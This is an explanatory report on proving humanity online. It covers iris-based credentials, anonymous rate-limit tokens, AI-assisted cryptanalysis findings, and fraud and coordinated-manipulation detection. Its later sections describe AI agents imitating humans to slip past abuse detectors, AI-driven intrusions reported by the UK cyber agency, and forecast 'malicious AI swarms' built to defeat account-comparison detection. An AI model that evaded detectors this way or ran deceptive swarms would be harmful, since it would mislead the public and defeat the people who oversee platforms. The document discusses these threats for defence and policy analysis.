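An issuer needs some basis for believing that an applicant is a person and has not applied before. Identity specialists call this the root of trust, and there are four main candidates:

| Root of trust | How the issuer looks for repeat enrolment | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Searches its records for the document or tax number | Reuses checks that states already make | Leaves out people without papers; someone with two passports might enrol twice |
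| Biometrics | Compares a scan of the body with all earlier scans | Works across borders and without papers | Needs trustworthy scanners, and errors grow with enrolment |
| Vouching by others | Asks members to vouch for newcomers and looks for suspicious groups | Needs neither a state nor a scanner | Members can vouch for people who don't exist |
| Device | Checks a key built into a phone or security chip | Quick and cheap | Counts devices, and anyone can buy more |

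Devices are the weakest candidate. Adler and colleagues point out that hardware keys are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people. Vouching has not yet worked at scale. Proof of Humanity, whose members vouch for applicants who submit a video, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

Government documents look like the easiest basis for personhood credentials, because most of the offline work is already done. The paper suggests that a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, and notes that British Columbia already issues something similar. Its authors disagree about which basis is best, and the paper endorses none.

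### World ID, the largest biometric system

World ID, formerly Worldcoin, uses iris scans to check whether an applicant has already enrolled. The applicant visits an Orb, a spherical camera that photographs the eyes and converts the pattern of each iris into a numerical code. The system compares these codes with those of existing users. If it finds no match, it registers a credential whose secret stays on the applicant's phone.

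The comparison must be very accurate because each newcomer is checked against everyone already enrolled. With 6 million people enrolled, a scanner that confused two strangers once in 6 million comparisons would wrongly match each newcomer to one existing member on average. To turn away only one honest applicant in a thousand, it could make that mistake at most once in 6 billion comparisons. This is a good reason to use irises, which differ from person to person much more reliably than faces do.

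World announced six million sign-ups in July 2024, which Adler and colleagues cite as the largest figure for any system of this kind. That figure is more than two years old, and the spread of World's app is a poor guide to growth since then because people can download it without passing the iris check. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reported in October that the app handles three types of proof, but that the one called Proof of Human still requires a visit to an Orb. Some governments have also restricted World's data collection.

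Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's initial development. He also runs OpenAI, where several of the credentials paper's authors worked. They disclose the connection and say that they are not endorsing World ID. They also warn that a cryptocurrency can complicate the relationship between an issuer and its users. World has a cryptocurrency, and its foundation raised $52 million by selling tokens in July 2026 to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, according to Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*.

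In *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske*, Knudsen (2026) reported for the Norwegian site Digi that World ID was being introduced at Zoom and several banks by October. These are odd places for a credential whose main strength is counting people anonymously, since a bank already knows its customers' names and a video meeting rarely needs a limit on accounts. The Arup employee whom deepfakes fooled on a video call needed to know whether the person on screen was the chief financial officer. A personhood credential would not have shown this, because a fraudster is also a person and could have presented a valid one.

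World's banking product goes beyond the basic credential for a similar reason. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes a combination of cryptographic credentials, checks on AI agents and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. Liveness checks provide evidence that someone is present, but they have to keep up with improving imitations, a problem that credentials were supposed to avoid.

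### What AI has done to the cryptography

Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI systems can't bypass state-of-the-art cryptography because nobody, human or AI, knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems. In late 2026, AI companies announced two unrelated sets of findings relevant to this premise.

At the end of November, Anthropic released findings on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has based two post-quantum standards on it, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Anthropic described a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind such systems, but running it would take a large quantum computer.

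In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack on the standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe".

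The attack matters to theorists because its running time grows far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. If n measures the size of each structured component of a lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the running time is about n raised to a multiple of log n. Enlarging the components would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had thought. The two standards instead reach their higher security levels by using more components and keeping n at 256. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but can't yet tell whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

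On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed the other findings, which affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies are keeping the methods secret and say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

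The NSA did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The best clue is the list of algorithms it told operators to look for. The list covers the most widely used elliptic curves, which have 256-bit keys, but not two larger curves or the older RSA system (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Bellovin also inferred that some curves are no longer strong enough. Neither had official confirmation.

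This could matter a great deal for personhood credentials, because many anonymous credentials use elliptic-curve cryptography. It relies on a harder version of the earlier puzzle of finding x from 2ˣ, using points on a curve instead of remainders. Some of the most compact credentials also use pairings, an extra operation available on certain curves, and the NSA's list includes pairing-based cryptography. BBS signatures, a leading scheme for anonymous credentials, normally use a pairing-friendly curve called BLS12-381, which Valsorda counts as a 256-bit curve for this purpose.

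The consequences differ for each part of a credential:

| Part of the credential | Anthropic's lattice attack | A practical attack on 256-bit curves, if one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Offline step and search for repeat enrolment | No effect | No effect |
| Issuer's signature | No effect unless it uses lattices; impractical against ML-DSA | If the signature uses such a curve, an attacker could forge credentials |
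| Zero-knowledge proof | No effect unless it uses lattices | In some designs, an attacker could prove false statements |
| Pseudonym | No effect if the phone computes it with an ordinary hash function | No effect with an ordinary hash function; in designs that use such a curve, an attacker might link old accounts |

Forgery would be the worst outcome. An attacker who worked out an issuer's private signing key from its public one could create valid credentials for people who don't exist. Services could not distinguish these from real ones, so the limit of m × k would fail unnoticed. The issuer could switch to a sound signature scheme and keep its enrolment records, but every holder would need a new credential.

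Replacing the cryptography is also harder for personhood credentials than for an ordinary website. ML-DSA produces normal signatures, and NIST did not design it for anonymous credentials. Cryptographers can build zero-knowledge proofs around post-quantum signatures, but these are generally larger or slower than proofs built on pairings. CIRG recommends systems that let engineers quickly replace a scheme if it fails, which is necessary for a credential meant to last for years.

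The 2024 premise therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. An AI agent still can't get a second account by acting human, and nobody has reported an AI system forging a personhood credential. But AI can now help find flaws in the mathematics behind these credentials, so an issuer can't assume that a signature scheme that is safe when people enrol will stay safe for as long as they hold their credentials.

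### What a credential leaves unproved

Even with perfect cryptography, a credential doesn't show that its holder is honest or that the holder wrote a particular message. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who has an AI agent run a romance scam from a verified dating profile. Another user might post misleading AI-generated text from a verified account. Adler and colleagues argue that credentials would still limit such people to a few accounts. A scammer with one profile reaches fewer victims than a scammer with hundreds, and a false story spreads less easily without a crowd of fake supporters.

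Personhood credentials are a good defence where the harm depends on the number of accounts, as it does in polls, reviews and free trials. They do little for someone who wants to know whether a human is typing. A dating site that forbids its users to delegate their conversations would still need other evidence, and the paper suggests watching for accounts that are active at all hours. Advertisers have the same problem, since a credential obtained last year doesn't show that a person is looking at the screen today.

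A credential also doesn't reveal who its holder is. A service that makes video avatars couldn't use it to check that customers are copying their own faces. Someone harmed by an agent couldn't use it to find and sue the agent's principal. The credential lets a service hold someone accountable only by cutting off their access, which may be enough for a forum but is a light penalty for a large fraud.

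The service has to discover that an account has done something wrong before it can impose even that penalty. The credential can stop a banned scammer from returning under a new name, but it doesn't help the service recognise the scam.

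## The case for judging conduct instead of humanity

A romance scam does the same damage whether a person or an AI agent writes the messages, so some people conclude that services should stop asking whether visitors are human. In Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Thibault Meunier writes that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". The argument goes as follows:

1. Services check visitors to prevent particular harms, such as overloaded servers, fake accounts and fraud.
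2. People cause these harms too. The broker that the FTC sued over Taylor Swift tickets says it used no bots at all.
3. Many agents cause none of them. One of Meunier's examples is a fan who automates a ticket purchase because the sale opens at night.
4. Even a perfect test for humanity would therefore admit some people who do harm and turn away some agents that don't. A service would do better to test for the harm.

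*People vs AI* (Leichter, 2025) calls the distinction between humans and non-humans a "bad shortcut" to trust. Bank customers trust an adviser because the adviser really works for the bank, and Leichter trusts the bank's chatbot for the same reason. It would make no difference if the chatbot pretended to be human.

How well blocking software works as a way to stop resellers depends on who uses software. Suppose a ticket site receives 600 orders placed by hand, 60 of them from resellers, and 400 placed by software. Twenty years ago, resellers might have placed 390 of those 400, so blocking software would have stopped 390 bad orders and ten good ones. If fans' agents now place 300 of the 400, a test that still identifies humans perfectly is a poor way to choose which orders to accept, because it blocks 300 orders from fans and only 100 from resellers. In both cases, the 60 orders that resellers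 place by hand get through.

The fourth step is weaker than the others, because it assumes that a service can recognise the harm in time. A reseller's order for six tickets looks like a fan's until the tickets go back on sale. An online poll may contain no harmful act to find, since each of 1,000 fake accounts casts one unobjectionable vote. Meunier also accepts that detecting automation "remains critical".

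The argument works best for harms that depend on volume. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that bots do harm because they can operate beyond human scale. A site that could limit how much each visitor does would not need to know who or what the visitor is. But it would need a way to keep applying the limit when the visitor comes back.

### The rate-limit trilemma

Meunier argues that a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, which means no single organisation decides who takes part; anonymity; and accountability, which means misuse has consequences for whoever is responsible.

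| Properties kept | Property lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | Accountable | The open web, where a blocked visitor can return as a stranger |
| Decentralised and accountable | Anonymous | "Log in with" buttons, which tell another company where the user goes |
| Anonymous and accountable | Decentralised | No widely used system for visitors, according to Cloudflare |

Apple's Private Access Tokens come fairly close to the last pair. Since 2022, Apple devices have received limited batches of anonymous tokens that they can show to websites. Mozilla says these tokens have shown that rate limits work, but objects that they tie users to Apple's rules about acceptable software. The tokens also provide only weak accountability, because they cap what a user can do but don't punish misuse.

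Meunier offers no proof of the trilemma, and whether it holds depends on what "decentralised" means. If it means that no authority vouches for anyone, Douceur's theorem supports the trilemma, because one person can create many anonymous identities and abandon those with bad records. If it means that several independent authorities vouch for people, a system can have all three properties to a large degree. Personhood credentials from several issuers come close, but there is still a trade-off, because each extra issuer gives a banned user another way back in. Meunier seems to accept this weaker reading, since the same article describes decentralisation as mandatory for the open web and expresses hope for a system with all three properties.

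### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass is a protocol that lets a visitor prove they passed an earlier check without revealing who they are. Cloudflare has accepted its tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mostly for services that hide their users' internet addresses. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how it could work for AI agents. For a fan whose agent runs on an AI company's servers, the four roles would be:

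- **Attester:** the AI company, which has the fan log in and decides how many tokens the fan may have, such as 100 an hour.
- **Issuer:** an organisation that trusts the attester and signs the tokens.
- **Client:** the fan's agent, which stores the tokens and spends one on each request.
- **Site:** the ticket seller, which decides which issuers to trust.

The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign each token's serial number without seeing it. An example with small numbers shows how this is possible. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 private.

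1. The agent picks a serial number, 17, and a random number, 2, to disguise it. It calculates 17 × 2³ = 136, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 4.
2. The issuer signs by raising 4 to the power of its private number. 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 16, which it sends back.
3. The agent divides 16 by its random number to remove the disguise. The result, 8, is the signature on 17.
4. The agent later shows the site 17 and 8. The site checks that 8³ leaves a remainder of 17 and that nobody has used this serial number before.

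The issuer saw only 4 and 16, and the site sees only 17 and 8. Other serial numbers with other disguises would also have produced 4, so the issuer and the site can't match their records even if they work together. Anyone can find the private number in this example by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real tokens use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split numbers of that size.

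Privacy Pass has two serious limits. Each token works only once, so 1,000 requests require 1,000 signatures and about 500 kilobytes of extra traffic. Sites also can't withdraw tokens after misuse. A client that receives 100 tokens and attacks the site with its second request still has 98 valid ones. The site can block that request, but it can't identify the client's other tokens. As IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* points out, a hundred tokens from one client look the same as one token from each of a hundred clients.

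### Credits that a site can withhold

Two newer designs each address one of these limits. With Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC), the issuer signs one credential, which the client can use up to a fixed number of times at each site. The client can make several requests at once, but a site that notices misuse still can't cancel the remaining uses.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) make cancellation possible because the client needs a new token from the site after every request. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, describe a token that contains a serial number and a balance. Suppose a ticket site gives each new client 100 credits and charges one credit to view a page:

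1. The agent reveals its token's serial number. It gives a zero-knowledge proof that the site signed the token and that the balance covers the price.
2. The site checks that the serial number is new and shows the page.
3. The site signs a replacement token worth one credit less. It can't see the new serial number or the balance, so it doesn't know whether the agent has 99 credits left or nine.

The balance has to stay hidden because a site could otherwise give one visitor an unusual balance, such as 8,317 credits, and recognise them by it later. The agent proves that it isn't overdrawn by showing that its remaining balance fits into a fixed number of binary digits, without revealing the digits. A balance of 69 takes only seven binary digits (1000101), but in ACT's arithmetic −1 becomes a number about 250 binary digits long, so an overdrawn agent would fail the test.

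The site can then treat a fan's agent and a reseller's agent differently, according to what they do:

| Stage | Fan's agent | Credits left | Reseller's agent | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives a token | 100 | Receives a token | 100 |
| Browsing | Views 30 pages | 70 | Views 30 pages | 70 |
| Next request | Buys two tickets, and the site adds 30 credits | 100 | Asks to hold 200 seats, for which the site charges 50 credits | 20 |
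| After that | Continues as normal | 100 | Tries again, and the site issues no new token | None it can use |

The reseller's last 20 credits are worthless because the agent has already revealed the serial number of the token that holds them. With 100 Privacy Pass tokens, the agent would have made the same 32 requests and still had 68 tokens left.

This makes agents accountable without identifying them, but the site can't link one request to the next, so the balance is its only record of what an agent has done. Cloudflare acknowledges that attack patterns may emerge only across many requests and describes ACT's defence against them as "rudimentary". IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a proposal for letting bots prove they are trustworthy without being named, rules out block lists and audits of a bot's behaviour for the same reason. Anonymous tokens therefore hide some of the best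 conduct signals, such as 49 accounts that all buy tickets to the same concert. A ticket seller can still compare payment cards and addresses at the checkout, but a site that people only read has no such details to compare.

ACT also relies on Curve25519, an elliptic curve of roughly the size that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe. If that is true of Curve25519, an attacker could forge credits. The attacker still couldn't use the tokens to trace people's earlier visits, because ACT's unlinkability doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

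### The fresh-start objection

ACT itself doesn't stop the reseller from coming back and asking for another 100 credits. If every stranger gets them, losing a token has no consequence. A record matters only if a bad one is hard to replace, so something has to limit new starts, such as an account, a device, money or a person.

Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are working on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would limit access to new credentials by relying on something already scarce elsewhere on the web. Suppose the fan pays for a virtual private network (VPN). The VPN company could act as an "anchor" and give the fan's browser a few anonymous endorsements. When the fan first visits the ticket site, the browser exchanges one endorsement for a credential with a balance, much like the token in the example. The site can tell that an anchor it trusts has vouched for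 the visitor, but not which one. It can refuse an endorsement it has already accepted, so the reseller needs another endorsement each time they start again with a new credential.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, the technical design behind PACT, express the objection as a formula. If an attacker can make X requests before the site cuts off a credential, and has E endorsements, then

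**total access = X × E**

An attacker with 1,000 endorsements who can make 100 requests with each gets 100,000 requests. The site can halve that number by noticing misuse twice as fast or by making endorsements twice as scarce. Better judgement of conduct can make up for weaker limits on new endorsements, but only up to a point. If attackers can get unlimited endorsements, even one useful request from each lets them continue forever. A ticket reseller is nearly in that position because they need only one order from each account.

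Hiding the anchor protects visitors' privacy but makes the limit harder to manage. The site can't give more credit to visitors with a stronger anchor, because that would reveal which anchor they used. Mozilla says every visitor's starting balance would therefore have to suit the weakest anchor the site accepts. It also proposes that sites measure how much abuse comes through each anchor, using encrypted totals that don't expose individuals.

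PACT still leaves room for human checks. According to Schlesinger (2026), a May workshop on PACT gave top priority to letting visitors who pass a check on one site skip it on others. An anchor may even endorse people for solving a CAPTCHA, which would make an endorsement as cheap as paying a CAPTCHA farm to solve one. When Cloudflare announced PACT in June 2026, it said that the tokens would prove "that a human is in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with Meunier's argument, and the design doesn't guarantee that it's true, because an agent can use its principal's credential and the site can't tell from the credential which of them is visiting.

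### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has standardised Privacy Pass, but its successors are much less settled. According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, a working group adopted one of them, ARC, in October 2025, on the condition that cryptographers approve it before the group finishes its work. By early September 2026, however, the draft *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) had expired, and the IETF listed it as a "Dead WG Document" without giving a reason.

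Interest seems to have moved towards ACT and MoLE. The April version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* used ARC, while the July version describes MoLE with credentials based on ACT. Neither was close to becoming a standard. Schlesinger and Katz's February draft of ACT was an individual proposal due to expire in August. The July draft of MoLE is also an individual proposal, and its section on measuring abuse from each anchor contains only a note about what to discuss. The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE, but it does not belong to a working group. Manic (2026) reported in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites could not yet use PACT at the end of July.

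### Making new starts expensive

Supporters of judging conduct reply to the fresh-start objection that scarcity doesn't have to come from being human. A site deters an attacker if each new start costs more than the attacker expects to earn before the next ban. The candidates differ in how they affect honest users and attackers:

| Source of scarcity | Cost to an honest user | Cost to an attacker |
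|---|---|---|
| Existing account or subscription | Usually nothing extra | The price or upkeep of each extra account |
| Device | Nothing extra for someone who owns a suitable one | The price of more devices |
| Payment | The fee | The same fee, which a profitable attack recovers |
| Computation | A short wait and some battery power | Usually far less than a cent |
| Personhood credential | Enrolling once | Finding other people who will lend or sell theirs |

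The cleverest of these uses an existing subscription as the scarce resource. A fan who already pays for a virtual private network gets the endorsement at no extra cost, whereas a reseller has to buy subscriptions just to get endorsements. Free accounts are less promising. Mozilla counts email addresses and phone numbers as naturally scarce, but Adler and colleagues consider them too easy to collect in bulk. Both could be right about different attackers. Phone numbers may be scarce enough to stop someone who wants to copy a news site, but they would not deter a ticket broker with SIM boxes.

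A site can also give new accounts very little access and expand it as they build a record of good conduct. Nobody can build a six-month record in an afternoon, and a ban destroys it. But AI agents can keep thousands of accounts active and polite. If this costs five cents a month per account, a six-month record costs 30 cents, which is too much for a spammer who earns five cents per account but trivial for a ticket reseller. Agents can also pass the site's test of good conduct by imitating well-behaved people.

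Payment has the same weakness against profitable attacks. A refundable deposit would be fairer to honest users than a fee, because they would get their money back. But the site could keep the deposit only when it recognised misuse, so a reseller whose orders looked ordinary would lose nothing. Paying by card also usually reveals the buyer's identity, at least to the payment company. ACT can hide how a customer uses prepaid credits, but it doesn't hide the purchase of the credits.

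Some sites already set their visitors calculations known as proof of work. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1993 as a way to discourage junk email. In a common version, the site gives the visitor's computer some data, and the computer tries different numbers until a one-way function of the data and the number gives a result that starts with, say, 20 binary zeros. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of succeeding, so the computer needs about a million tries on average, but the site can check the answer with a single calculation.

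Computing power, however, is very cheap. Suppose the task takes a fan's laptop one second, and an attacker can rent an equally fast processor for two cents an hour. A million new starts would take about 278 hours of processor time and cost the attacker roughly $5.60. To raise the price of each start to just one cent, the site would have to make the fan wait half an hour. Owners of old phones would wait even longer, while attackers could buy specialised hardware. Douceur's point about tests taken one after another applies here too.

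Proof of work is still useful when each request is worth almost nothing to the attacker. For example, a site uses some computing power to check each endorsement, so an attacker could try to overwhelm it by sending millions of false ones. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest making the sender do at least as much work for each endorsement as the site does to reject it.

Costs of this kind can replace checks for human users where a site only needs to make abuse unprofitable. But if a poll charges one dollar for each account, anyone with $1,000 can buy 1,000 votes, and all 1,000 accounts can have perfect records. The poll needs to limit each person to one vote, which costs can't do. PACT could help, since an issuer of personhood credentials could act as an anchor, but the poll would have to accept only that anchor. If it also accepted phone numbers or subscriptions, people could again buy extra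 votes for the price of whichever was cheapest.

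## Can fraud, manipulation and crime be detected without knowing who is human?

Anonymous credits let a site cut off an agent that misbehaves, but somebody has to notice the misbehaviour first. People who want to drop checks for human users usually suggest looking for fraud, illegal activity or manipulation instead. How well this works depends on what evidence each kind of misbehaviour leaves, who sees it and whether they see it in time.

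### Fraud

Fraud usually has a victim, and many victims complain. When a thief buys concert tickets with a stolen card, the cardholder eventually disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back from the seller. Sellers call this a chargeback, and they use past chargebacks to score new orders:

1. The seller records facts about each order, such as the age of the account, how many cards it has tried and how many other accounts have used the same card.
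2. Over the following weeks and months, chargebacks and complaints mark some of these orders as fraudulent.
3. The seller, or a payment company working for it, trains a model to estimate from the recorded facts how likely a new order is to be fraudulent.
4. The seller accepts the new order, declines it or asks an employee to review it.

The seller can choose the cut-off by comparing costs. Suppose an honest order earns $20 and a fraudulent one loses $180. If p is the probability of fraud, accepting an order earns an average of

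**20 × (1 − p) − 180 × p**

dollars, which is more than zero only if p is below 10%. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether a human placed the order.

Systems that look for abusive accounts work in much the same way. Their labels come from user reports and earlier bans, and the behavior they track includes how many strangers a new account contacts in its first hour.

Evidence of card fraud is spread across several companies. The ticket seller knows what the account did on its site, the card network can tell whether the same card was just used at three other shops, and the bank knows what the cardholder normally buys. A thief's order may therefore look odd to the bank even if it looks ordinary to the seller.

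AI agents can remove some of this evidence. They can browse at a human pace and keep up a romance scam for months without the clumsy phrasing that used to give scammers away. But they can't make a stolen card legitimate, and the money still has to end up somewhere the fraudster can reach it. Even if a deepfake video call convinces a customer to send money, the bank can still check whether that customer has paid the recipient before.

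The main weakness of training a fraud model on disputed charges is delay. Cardholders often have about four months to dispute a charge, so a new trick can work for a while before the model has any examples of it. Some victims of romance scams are too ashamed to report them. A ticket reseller who pays with their own cards causes no chargebacks, because no cardholder has lost anything and the fans who missed out have no charge to dispute.

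Purchases by agents also make the old examples less useful. A fan's agent may check out within seconds, from a data-centre address that it shares with thousands of other customers. A model trained on human shoppers may treat both as signs of fraud. The seller can retrain it, but only after complaints reveal which agents' orders were bad. Even then, a charge disputed because an agent bought the wrong seats gets the same label as one disputed because of theft. HUMAN Security's example of two agents that behave alike at the checkout illustrates the difficulty, but it doesn't measure how many honest orders sellers now decline.

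### Illegal activity

A website can rarely use illegality as a signal, because the law differs from place to place. Since 2021, Ireland has banned reselling tickets to many large events above face value, while many US states allow it. Much illegal activity also happens off the site. Two people may chat politely on a forum, then hand over stolen goods in a car park. Courts can settle whether something was illegal, but they take a long time. Eight months after the FTC sued the ticket broker, the judge had decided only that the case could go ahead.

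Computer break-ins give the strongest reason to ignore whether the culprit is human. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for red teaming, in which an organisation has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Compared with human attackers who lacked these tools, the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and were cheap to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

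Deleting a forgotten access key shuts out both humans and AI agents, so a company doesn't need to know which of them would have used it. The NCSC also found the agents "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, but warned that this could change if the tools' makers put more effort into stealth.

The agency's observations leave out any break-in that nobody noticed or reported. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that, a week later, the NCSC described new test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability". Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. The institute ran the exercise without active defenders, so the results don't show whether anyone would have spotted the attack. But they make it less safe to assume that AI attackers will only find holes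 that a careful organisation would already have closed.

The approach also works poorly against other kinds of abuse. The owner of a computer system decides who may enter, so anyone else who uses a key is an intruder from the first attempt. But a forum invites everyone to post, and an abusive account mostly does what other members do.

### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Most signals from an account's behaviour raise the probability of abuse without proving it. A new account that messages fifty strangers might belong to a scammer or to somebody organising a school reunion. Because most accounts belong to honest users, wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

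Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A detector with 95% recall flags 950 of the abusers. If it also has a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 other accounts. The service now has 10,940 flagged accounts, and only 8.7% of them are abusive. The table shows how this changes with the quality of the detector:

| Recall | False positive rate | Abusers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
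|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 1% | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83.3% |

Better imitation mainly lowers recall, the share of abusers that a detector catches. If recall falls from 95% to 50%, 500 of every 1,000 abusers escape instead of 50, while the number of honest people flagged stays the same. A service that wants its flags to be reliable gains much more from reducing false positives than from raising recall, even if reducing them lowers recall.

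It could also check the flagged accounts again. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 903 of the abusers and only 100 of the others, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But detectors often make the same mistakes. If both flag data-centre addresses, for example, an honest fan's agent that fails the first will probably fail the second.

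An employee who spent five minutes on each of the 10,940 flagged accounts would need more than 900 hours to review them. Banning them all would punish about ten honest users for every abuser. A service can instead slow the accounts down, hold their payments or ask for more evidence, which honest users can often provide. That evidence might well be proof that the user is human, requested only from accounts whose conduct has already raised concern.

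### How coordination gives accounts away

Manipulation can occur without any objectionable messages. Suppose 1,000 accounts each post that a proposed road would bring noise to a village. The claim is true and everyone is free to make it. If one property developer runs all the accounts, the developer misleads readers only about how many people object.

In the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people without their consent. On the other side of the debate, one college student had used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names. The report came more than three years after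 the commission voted to repeal its net neutrality rules in December 2017, too late to inform the decision.

Platforms look for such campaigns by comparing accounts with each other. According to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, detectors generally search for activity so similar across accounts that it is unlikely to be independent. A typical method has four steps:

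1. The platform chooses traces that accounts might share, such as the minute of a post, an internet address, a payment card or an unusual phrase.
2. It scores each pair of accounts by the traces they have in common, and gives less weight to common traces, such as a link to a major newspaper.
3. It connects the pairs whose scores would be very unlikely by chance.
4. Investigators examine the clusters of connected accounts.

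Setting the threshold is hard because even rare coincidences add up when many accounts are compared. Suppose two unconnected accounts each post in ten different minutes of a day, chosen at random. The chance that they share three or more of those minutes is only about 1 in 35,000. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 14 million innocent pairs would share that many. Eight shared minutes would almost never happen by chance, even among that many pairs.

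Thousands of real people may react to a goal or a court verdict within the same minute. Schroeder and colleagues warn that genuine grassroots campaigns also often come in bursts, which makes them hard to tell from fake ones.

Agents that vary their habits and take their time would weaken each kind of evidence to a different degree:

| Sign | Why it links accounts | What varied, patient agents do | What may remain |
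|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One script posts for all of them | Keep separate hours and wait days between posts | More activity whenever the operator needs it |
| Similar text | The operator pastes the same message | Rewrite the message in many voices | The same position, target or link |
| Shared infrastructure | Accounts use the same addresses, phones or cards | Very little, since the operator still has to buy separate ones | Bulk purchases, bills and mistakes |

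Shared infrastructure should remain useful as evidence the longest, because fluent writing doesn't give anyone a new phone or bank card. But it will become more ambiguous as more people use agents. If 1,000 villagers ask the same AI assistant to help them object to the road, their comments may arrive from the same data centre in similar prose, and a detector could wrongly conclude that one person or group was behind them all. Schroeder and colleagues point out that such tools, if openly disclosed, could help people take part who lack time or don't speak the language well.

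Investigators catch some networks that try to look like unrelated people. In its threat report for early 2025, Meta said it had removed 658 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and two Instagram accounts that targeted Romania. The operators had posed as locals interested in sport, travel and news, created profiles for some of these personas on other platforms, and used proxy addresses to hide their location. This is good evidence that such disguises can fail, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because Meta can only count the networks it has found.

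### What AI swarms might add

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2026, expect much better disguises. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Such a swarm could join communities long before its operator needed it, test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best. They predict that attackers will train swarms to match the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, which would undermine the basis for detecting swarms by comparing accounts.

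Schroeder and colleagues are making a forecast, and they present many of the harms as conditional. Their own historical example is a reason for caution about the effects. In 2016, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that relying on human staff limited how much the agency could post and how quickly it could adjust, and that AI could remove those limits.

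A deeper problem is that people don't report being persuaded by a fake person the way they dispute a fraudulent charge. A platform's examples of manipulation therefore come mostly from networks it has already caught, and a detector trained on them learns to find similar networks. Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, which at least come with correct labels. They also want outside audits, because platforms earn money from engagement and fake accounts can increase it. They say they aim to make attacks more expensive and more likely to be discovered, because they don't believe detection can stop every attack.

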